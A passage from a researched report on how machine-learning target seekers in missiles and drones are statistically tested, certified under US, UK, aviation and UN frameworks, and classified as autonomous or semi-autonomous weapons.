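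By this list's criteria, some of the best-known test results are weak evidence for certification. The policy recommends collecting verification data separately from training data where possible, but MSTAR's standard test uses the same vehicles on the same ground for both. The US Air Force recogniser that was used with a new sensor and at a new angle had been trained on data that were not relevant to that task.

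EASA, the European Union's civil aviation safety agency, expressed a similar view in 2026, writing that a learned model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it". Practice may not yet reflect this view. The European Defence Agency warns that developers typically train and test models on only a few curated datasets, separately from the larger systems the models will join.

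*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) proposes organising the evidence for American military AI around explicit claims about a system. Each claim is linked to its supporting evidence, such as records of where the training data came from and reports of security tests. This would help a reviewer notice a missing test, but someone still has to decide how many tests are enough.

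### How many trials are enough

Suppose a force wants 95% confidence that a seeker fails less than 1% of the time. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of getting through $n$ independent trials without a failure is

$$(1-p)^n$$

A seeker with a failure rate of exactly 1% has just over a 5% chance of passing 298 trials in a row, and just under a 5% chance of passing 299. A seeker that passes 299 in a row has therefore met the standard. If it fails once, it needs 473 trials in total to meet the standard.

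| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

This test is hard to pass even for a good seeker. A seeker that fails 0.5% of the time, half the permitted rate, has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 299 trials.

If each missile cost half a million dollars, 299 live firings would cost about $150 million, which few programmes could afford. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from simulation and carried flights, which can produce far more images than independent trials. Ten seconds of video at 30 frames a second gives 300 images, but if they all show one tank from nearly the same angle, they provide little more evidence than one trial.

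A standard formula gives a rough equivalent. If a run has $m$ frames and the results of any two frames have a correlation of $\rho$, the run is worth about

$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent trials. With 300 frames and a correlation of 0.9, the answer is 1.1. Twenty such runs would produce 6,000 images but count as about 22 trials. If the seeker made no mistakes in any of them, testers could rule out only a failure rate above about 13%.

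Benchmark results need the same caution. The best network made only one error on MSTAR's standard test. That would imply an error rate below 0.2% if every image were an independent trial, but the images show too few vehicles to support that claim about tanks elsewhere.

The number of trials also depends on the weapon's role, because a weapon that searches a wide area examines far more objects and so needs a much lower error rate per object. To show that it wrongly accepts fewer than one object in 10,000, testers would need it to reject 29,956 different non-targets without a mistake. A test programme adequate for a missile aimed at a chosen ship could be far too small for the same missile sent out to search.

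### Season, angle, terrain and target

The calculation assumes that the trials are a random sample of the situations the weapon will meet. Suppose a force expects to use it in four seasons, from three viewing angles, over four kinds of terrain and against five types of target. That makes 240 combinations. To show a failure rate below 1% in each of them, testers would need 71,760 trials (240 × 299).

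Testers could spread 299 trials over all the combinations, but then the result would apply only to the average. A seeker that always failed against one type of tank in winter woodland from a steep angle, and never failed otherwise, would have an average failure rate of one in 240, or 0.4%, which meets the standard. If testers chose their 299 trials at random, they would have a 29% chance of never trying the bad combination. A unit fighting in winter woodland would then have a certified seeker that did not work against that tank from a steep angle.

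Even a large number of trials does not cover conditions that testers left out. A network that succeeds thousands of times on open ground may still fail in a city, as the tests with changed scenes showed. An opponent makes this worse by looking for conditions in which the seeker fails, so wartime situations are not a random sample from any list testers could make beforehand.

This arithmetic applies equally to template matchers, because it uses only counts of successes and failures. A force that certified an older seeker after 20 firings had no better statistical grounds for trusting it than it would have for a network with the same record.

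Engineers may still need fewer trials for templates if they can calculate what happens between the conditions they tested. Normalised cross-correlation, for example, gives the same score when the whole scene gets brighter, so there is less reason to repeat every trial at every light level. A network has no such guarantee, so testers have to check how it performs as the light changes. But calculations can give false confidence, as the reliability forecasts for the Tomahawk's scene matcher did.

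### Retraining and adding a template

Adding a template for a new truck does not change the old templates' scores, so the seeker's output can change only where the new template matches best. Engineers can run the new template over their recorded images and inspect every image in which it scores highest. They still need new trials to measure how well the seeker recognises the truck and how often it mistakes other objects for the truck.

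Retraining a network can change its output for any image. Strictly, the 299 successes with the old weights therefore don't count towards testing the new ones. For this reason, JSP 936 requires tests of both old and new behaviour after retraining. One of the problems it lists is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses something it learned earlier.

Testers can run the new network on the old recordings instead of flying every mission again. If it gets all 299 right, the evidence is as good as before, provided nobody used those recordings to train or choose the new version. Engineers still need simulation or new flights, because if the new network picks out a different object halfway through an approach, the missile would turn and the camera would see things the recording doesn't contain.

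Testing many versions of a seeker can also produce a misleading pass. Suppose engineers train 20 versions, each with a failure rate of exactly 1%, and give each a fresh set of 299 trials. Any one version has only a 5% chance of passing, but there is a 64% chance that at least one of them will. If the engineers reported only the version that passed, it would look much more reliable than it is. Testing 20 threshold settings for a template matcher would create the same problem, but engineers who retrain a network every few weeks have many more opportunities to make this mistake.

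Older seekers also needed retesting after changes. The infrared Maverick's engineers knew exactly which thresholds they had changed but still needed trials to find out whether the change worked.

### The American directive

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, which the government ordered the department to revise in June 2026. It requires realistic testing of both autonomous weapons and those whose targets an operator selects, including against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. This requirement applies however the department buys the weapon.

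The directive sets no required number of trials or maximum failure rate. Tests must provide "sufficient confidence", and the chance and consequences of unintended engagements must fall to "acceptable levels". A single figure would make little sense for weapons that range from ship defences to small drones. But under this wording officials could accept 30 trials or 3,000, and the public can't tell how many they required.

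The directive requires appropriate testing of any change made to the weapon after the first operational tests, to ensure that the change has not weakened critical safety features. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) interprets this as covering changes that result from machine learning. The directive also requires tests to confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram an AI system with new data. Quick reprogramming is useful when an enemy introduces a new decoy, but each update also needs testing, which limits how fast a force can safely update the weapon.

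Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use, but weapons that only attack targets an operator has selected are exempt. Gray notes that much of the target recognition in American munitions falls under this exemption, because the missiles lock on after launch to something a person has chosen. A force could therefore replace the templates in such a missile with a neural network without the senior review, although it would still have to test the missile.

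An approved autonomous weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or operating environment change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Officials have to judge whether retraining has that effect. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review for urgent military need. According to the Congressional Research Service, a law for the 2026 fiscal year requires the defence department to notify Congress of any waiver.

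### JSP 936 in practice

Britain's policy covers all military AI, from office software to weapons. Developers must define the conditions in which the AI has performed acceptably, demonstrate its performance across them, and show that it behaves safely outside them. For a seeker, safe behaviour might mean rejecting every object and ending the attack. Users must monitor whether conditions stay within the approved range. The crew launching a missile would have to do most of this monitoring before launch, since they may have no contact with the missile afterwards.

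The policy allows developers to argue that AI is no riskier than the technology or human decisions it replaces. This fits the view of learned recognition as a better component, but to make the argument, developers need a failure rate for the old seeker, measured in similar conditions. Publicly available service records rarely provide one. The policy also says developers must not use AI in applications where tracing and prediction are so poor that the risk is too great.

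In its cover note to JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence calls the policy an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the tools for meeting it are still in development. Teams that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how they will comply. In October 2025 the ministry still described JSP 936 as its principal framework for adopting AI safely. The policy has since gained a handbook for developers and suppliers, which Whittaker summarises in *AI and Defence*. The handbook includes templates for recording a model's purpose, performance and limitations, and treats assurance as a cycle that continues after the system enters service.

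### Civil aviation's unfinished standard

Aircraft makers have the same difficulty, because their software standards also depend on tracing requirements to lines of code. Civil rules don't govern missiles, but a finished aviation standard would give weapon engineers a tested method to borrow.

SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, formed a joint committee on AI in 2019. Its first publication, SAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, analysed why engineers could not reliably apply existing standards to AI. The committee then began work on a standard, ARP6983 to SAE and ED-324 to EUROCAE, for developing and certifying aircraft equipment that uses machine learning.

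The standard, ED-324, is behind schedule. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. At that time, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) expected to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's web page, now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026, and shows a committee meeting on 7 December.

The same page describes AI as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". This is misleading for a classifier with frozen weights, which usually gives the same output for the same input, even though that output is hard to predict.

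EASA is writing regulations at the same time. Bailey (2025) reports in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that the agency opened a consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply them to particular areas of aviation. EASA has also proposed extending its technical guidance to "advanced automation", in which the human user may be absent during the operation. That is the closest civil counterpart to a weapon that has lost contact with its operator, although an aircraft system does not usually face an opponent trying to deceive it.

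### Fewer testers and faster approval in the United States

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to DOT&E, the Pentagon office that independently oversees operational tests. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the cuts reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 weapon programmes on its list. Staff told the auditors they had to cover more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and that this made troops more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults.

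A letter from Senator Warren's office (2026), which opposes the cuts, quotes further figures from the audit. The testing office's authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, and its list of programmes shrank from 265 to 173. The shorter list overstates the loss of testing. According to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, the testing office dropped some programmes because their tests were complete, or because the department had cancelled or merged them. The audit identified a risk but did not confirm that any faulty weapon had reached troops.

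New kinds of seeker may be more likely than established ones to be bought through the middle tier of acquisition, a faster purchasing route. Scanlon (2026) reported in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 projects on that route in February 2026. The office's staff told GAO they were concerned that the armed services could use the route to avoid some operational tests. Directive 3000.09 still requires testing of weapons outside the office's oversight, but the service that wants the weapon would judge its own results.

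Pressure for speed is also growing. Weaver (2026) reports in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* that President Trump directed the military in June 2026 to adopt AI faster. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth told officials in a November memo to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction". Waiting is risky when drones are flying over military bases, but an official who wants another hundred trials now has to report the delay, and the memo covers weapons that may need to tell a hostile drone from a harmless aircraft.

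Testing can be made faster without being reduced. In December 2025 GAO recommended that the department involve testers earlier and test in repeated rounds, partly with detailed computer models of the weapon. This approach would suit a seeker that engineers retrain often. The department fully agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations, but according to the letter from Warren's office, it had carried out none of them by August 2026.

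Staff cuts affect the testing of both kinds of seeker, but they weaken the evidence for learned seekers more. That evidence depends almost entirely on the trials and on whether someone independent checked that the trials covered the right conditions.

The public can also see less of the test results. By the end of July 2026, DOT&E had removed its unclassified annual reports from its website. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) describes the removal and the protests from Congress. The office's earlier reports are one reason outsiders know how the Sensor Fuzed Weapon used heat and height to find a target. Without similar reports on learned seekers, outsiders will find it harder to compare them with seekers like that one.

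## How states and scholars classify weapons with learned perception

American policy and the draft United Nations rules both classify a weapon by who selects its target. Neither has a separate class for weapons that use machine learning, although both impose some duties related to it. Scholars disagree about whether this is the right way to classify these weapons.

### The American definitions

Under the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, a weapon is autonomous if it can select and engage targets by itself after activation. It still counts as autonomous even if an operator can stop it, so Rafael's assurance that a person could stop the Sea Breaker missile would not make the missile semi-autonomous.

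A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It may find, identify and rank possible targets and steer itself to one, as long as the operator decides which to attack. A specific target group is a discrete set of objects, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than tanks in general or all tanks of one model.

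Under the directive, many homing missiles count as semi-autonomous even if they lock on after launch, provided the crew's tactics and procedures "maximize the probability" that the seeker has only the selected targets in view when it switches on. The classification therefore depends on how the crew uses the missile. The Harpoon that hit the freighter Jagvivek would presumably have counted as semi-autonomous, because the crew had chosen a target ship and meant to hit nothing else. The directive sets no minimum probability, so a crew could follow the best available procedures and still leave a sizeable chance that another ship would be in view.

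"Autonomous" depends on what the weapon can do, while "semi-autonomous" depends on what its users intend, so a drone that could select targets but is never allowed to seems to fit both definitions. Noah Tan discusses this problem in his July 2026 Just Security article, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. One example is the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. It can recognise and track targets by itself, and Anduril has marketed it as needing only supervision, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack.

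The directive's approval rules partly settle such cases. A weapon qualifies for the semi-autonomous exemption from senior review only if its users don't intend it to work autonomously in any mode. Commanders also need specific approval before using an exempt weapon in a way the exemptions don't cover. A software function therefore triggers the review only when someone decides to use it.

These definitions do not depend on whether a weapon uses AI. When the department issued the current version, an official said that not all autonomous weapons would use AI (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). Those that do must meet extra requirements, such as following the department's ethical principles for AI. The technologies and data sources of every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must be transparent to, auditable by and explainable by the relevant staff. This includes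 template matchers, which can meet the standard much more easily than deep networks.

### A tank formation that breaks up

Tan gives an example in which the American categories become unclear. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The operator selected a specific target group, but it is uncertain whether the drones may now search the area for individual tanks.

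A tank moving at 30 kilometres an hour could be up to 10 kilometres away in any direction after 20 minutes, so the drones might have to search about 314 square kilometres. The radar system that Novak and colleagues tested in 1997 produced three false alarms in about 30 square kilometres. At that rate, the search would produce about 31 false alarms.

A better recogniser would reduce the false alarms, but even one that never misclassified a tractor as a tank could not distinguish tanks from the original formation from other tanks. In practice, the drones would be attacking a type of target rather than that specific formation.

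A weapon with learned perception might search for a long time and still count as semi-autonomous if it could recognise the individual vehicle its operator chose. In one Ukrainian test, an attack drone used photographs of a particular car to find it again. Doing this with tanks is harder because tanks of one model look alike. If it worked, better recognition would make the weapon follow its operator's choice of target more closely, which is the opposite of what critics of these weapons expect.

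### The revision of the directive

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the department on 5 June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The department does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest public one. According to Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, that text clarified the original 2012 policy without substantially changing it.

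The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI, and for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It does not call for new definitions of autonomous weapons. Robustness here means maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Taken literally, a learned seeker would struggle to meet that standard. The networks that Liu and colleagues trained on open ground did badly in cities, factories and woodland. Controllability means being able to monitor and correct a system, which nobody can do with a drone that has lost its radio link.

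A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a rapid update, mainly weaker safeguards and hurried testing (Gallego, 2026). One concern was that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing allied troops or local civilians so that the host country would restrict American access to its bases.

In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande propose a more fundamental change, which is to treat the whole chain of sensors, software and munitions as a weapon system in its own right. According to Small Wars Journal's *The drone is not the weapon. The software commanding it is* (2026), they object that the directive places autonomy in the munition, when software that assigns targets to hundreds of platforms may already be selecting those targets. For example, a force could run a neural network in a command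 centre and send its output as coordinates to a missile with no recogniser. Inspecting the missile would then not show how the force chose the target.

Some lawmakers have a similar concern. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning.

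### The United Nations working text

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 members that restricts particular arms. There is still no agreed international definition (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The closest thing to one is in the working text of the treaty's expert group, dated 18 December. *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as an integrated combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks.

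A weapon still fits this description if an operator sets the target's parameters. A missile programmed to find any enemy frigate is therefore autonomous under the UN text, as it is under the American directive.

| Weapon and use | American directive | UN working text |
|---|---|---|
| Missile that switches on its seeker near a ship the crew chose | Semi-autonomous | Probably outside the description |
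| Same missile sent to find any enemy frigate | Autonomous | Inside |
| Drone that follows a vehicle its pilot marked | Semi-autonomous | Probably outside |
| Warship's gun that fires at incoming missiles unless an operator stops it | Autonomous, with operator supervision | Probably inside |
| Anti-personnel mine | Not covered | Unclear, because states may still exclude some types of system |

Replacing a template matcher with a neural network would not change any of these entries, with one possible exception. The exception depends on the word "identify", which the group's chair put back into the text after an earlier version left it out, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament organisation that follows the talks. The text does not define the word. Read narrowly, it might not cover a missile that attacks anything hot enough, since such a missile arguably selects a target without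 identifying it. A searching heat seeker would then fall outside the description until engineers gave it a classifier. This reading would exclude some of the least discriminating weapons, which is a good reason to reject it.

### Where the UN text touches machine learning

The working text mentions machine learning once, in a provision that states should ensure a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". A network with frozen weights meets this condition because it does not learn in flight. A missile would fail it if it retrained itself during an attack and began to accept a new type of vehicle as a target.

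The clause might also apply to some handwritten software. Maurer and colleagues planned for their naval shell to switch to any man-made object if it could not find its intended target. The shell would then replace the observer's target with one that nobody had chosen, although a state could defend the rule by saying that engineers wrote it in advance.

Other clauses affect learned seekers without referring to them specifically. Under one, states should review any modification that significantly affects how an autonomous weapon identifies targets. Retraining the weapon's recogniser to accept another type of vehicle, or adding a template for that vehicle, would probably qualify. Under another, states should try to prevent bias in data sets, which matters most for trained networks.

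The review clause covers only weapons that are already autonomous. It would not apply if a force put a neural network into a missile whose crew chooses every target. American policy also requires a legal review of modifications to semi-autonomous weapons.

The working text also prohibits using autonomous weapons if their effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law of war requires "in the circumstances of their use". Opponents of learned seekers can use this clause more directly than any other. It would also restrict older weapons, such as a heat seeker sent to search a town.

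The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair told delegates, according to a United Nations transcript. The clauses described here come from the December 2025 version, and the final wording may differ. Another United Nations transcript shows that Turkey interprets the report's references to control and human judgment as creating no new legal standards and not requiring constant direct control of a weapon.

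### The Review Conference of November 2026

The treaty's members met in Geneva in November to decide what to do next. The meeting ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, Jurist reports, because decisions require consensus and states including the United States and Russia opposed the mandate. The United States preferred voluntary rules. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the existing law of war already covers these weapons.

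Instead, the conference gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draw up an international instrument. States will decide only at the end whether it should be binding. Switzerland's foreign ministry and the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of an immediate negotiating mandate. Stop Killer Robots counts 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one.

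The dispute in Geneva was about whether new law is needed and whether it should bind states. How a seeker recognises its target was not a main point of disagreement.

### The argument from function

The case for treating a learned seeker as the same kind of weapon has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The class of a weapon depends on its function, and above all on who selects the target.
2. Replacing a template matcher with a learned classifier leaves that function unchanged.
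3. The weapon therefore stays in the same class.

Scharre and Horowitz made the main version of this argument in 2015, distinguishing the relationship between person and machine from the machine's complexity. Tan takes a similar view of the directive's categories, which depend on whether the weapon is both able and permitted to select targets.

Critics can answer that function is not the only possible basis for a class, since treaties sometimes classify weapons by their technology. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts certain weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if, among other conditions, each submunition is designed to detect and engage a single target object. For countries that joined, whether a weapon is legal can therefore depend partly on its sensor. But this condition depends on whether the submunition detects a target, and a heat threshold could meet it as well as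 a neural network could.

Bondar and Mande do not dispute the first premise. Like the directive, they classify weapons by function, but they disagree with it about which part of the system performs that function.

The second premise is easier to dispute, because a force may use a weapon differently once it trusts the recogniser. American leaders kept LOCAAS out of service partly because they feared what it might attack during a wide search. With a better recogniser, they might have approved it. Defenders of the argument reply that the new use would change the weapon's class, and the recogniser would only be the reason for that use. The American directive works this way, since it generally requires senior approval for a weapon that gains an autonomous mode.

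That reply works if somebody notices the change. Suppose a unit lets its drones search for a lost target within 50 metres of where the pilot marked it. A few months later it lets them search within 200 metres, and then across the whole village. At some point the drones begin to select targets, although no single step looked like a decision to let them.

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts found this kind of gradual change in air defence systems, an older technology. In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), they argue that decades of automation reduced the operator's part in particular decisions to fire, and that states came to accept the smaller role as normal. Their evidence supports the objection to the second premise, but it isn't specific to machine learning, because most of the automation they studied did not depend on it.

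### The argument from foresight

Opponents start from what the users of a weapon need to know:

1. The people who use a weapon must be able to foresee its effects.
2. A learned seeker's criterion for accepting a target is not written anywhere that they, or its engineers, can read.
3. They can therefore foresee its effects less well than those of a handcrafted seeker, and the difference is one of kind.

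*Target Profiles* (2019), by Richard Moyes of Article 36, defines a target profile as the pattern of sensor data that a weapon treats as a target. A pressure mine's profile is any weight above a certain limit, and a soldier who lays one can work out that a child might set it off. A trained network's profile is the set of all images it would accept as targets, but nobody can write that set down.

The first premise needs qualifying, because the law of war does not demand perfect foresight. A mortar crew cannot tell exactly where a shell will land. The UN working text ties the requirement to the circumstances, so a seeker that often confuses tanks with tractors could be acceptable in a desert without tractors. Opponents can reply that a mortar crew knows how widely its shells scatter, and that this varies little from place to place. A network's error rate may change abruptly with the scenery,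 so its users may not know even roughly how often it will err.

The second premise is also open to a fair objection, because the older seeker's profile is unwritten too. Nobody has a list of all the images that its 1,800 templates would accept. But engineers can inspect each template and calculate its limits, which is harder to do for most deep networks.

The argument is weakest where it concludes from these premises that learned seekers differ in kind from rule-based and template-matching ones. Users rarely read a seeker's rules, whatever method it uses, and rely instead on trials and on what the engineers tell them. Arthur Holland Michel, in *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, treats predictability and understandability as separate properties. A weapon could behave predictably without anyone understanding how it works, and readable rules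 may not prevent surprises on a confusing battlefield.

The opponents' best reply is that reading a weapon's design gives some idea of how it will behave in conditions nobody tested. Engineers could tell without flying a Tomahawk that its summer map of a leafy city was unlikely to match in winter. With Shaya's network, they had to black out parts of the images to learn that it could identify vehicles by the ground around them, because they could not see this from its weights.

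But engineers have also misjudged readable designs, as when the forecasts for the Tomahawk's scene matcher were wrong. And some networks are fairly easy to read. Masarik and colleagues trained one whose templates still looked like vehicles. The argument is a good reason to keep a deep network within the conditions in which engineers have tested it, but it does not show that all learned seekers differ in kind from all handcrafted ones.

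### A difference of degree that becomes one of kind

Some writers focus more on how many kinds of object a seeker can recognise than on how it recognises them. Older seekers accepted a short list of large military objects, usually in places with few civilians. PAX says the list is already growing, and Sari expects machine learning to lengthen it. Each addition may be small, but together they could remove a protection that the old rules were based on.

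For *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (2023), Bode and Watts studied 24 weapons that circle over an area before they attack. They raise related concerns about the use of these weapons against people and in populated areas, and about growing uncertainty over how much control operators have. Their findings cover the whole class, including models without machine learning.

The same error rate can produce very different results depending on how many civilian objects a seeker examines. Suppose it wrongly accepts 1% of them as targets. If it searches only for radars in a region with 20 civilian ones, it will probably accept none of them, but if it searches for vehicles in a region with 50,000 civilian ones, it will accept about 500. A commander could plan around the first result but could hardly justify the second.

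The obvious objection to the middle view is that a gradual scale has no natural dividing point. If a weapon that recognises ten types of vehicle is an ordinary anti-tank missile, it is hard to see why adding an eleventh type, or a fortieth, should make it something else. Supporters can answer that some additions cross an existing legal boundary. If a second model of tank is added, the weapon's targets are still objects that are military by nature. Adding pickup trucks extends the targets to objects that are usually civilian, and adding people raises the questions of whether someone is surrendering or wounded, which do not arise for an empty vehicle.

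Official proposals already use boundaries of this kind. The GGE on LAWS text would have states limit the types of targets, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and restrict autonomous weapons to military objects. The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people is another example.

Another objection is that forces have widened the range of targets without machine learning. Mines attack people, and laser guidance let Brimstone crews hit pickup trucks. Defenders of the middle view can accept this. Learned perception is then one cause of the change and should not be used to define it. A rule against neural networks would not cover mines, but it would prohibit a missile that uses a network only to keep tracking the ship its crew chose.

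However, a rule about targets would be hard to enforce. Inspectors could examine a heat seeker's sensor, which limits what the weapon can look for. But a software update can add a new type of target to a drone with a camera and a neural network without changing the drone's exterior. The UN working text would call for a legal review of such an update if it significantly affected how the weapon identifies targets, but the state that wrote the update would carry out the review.
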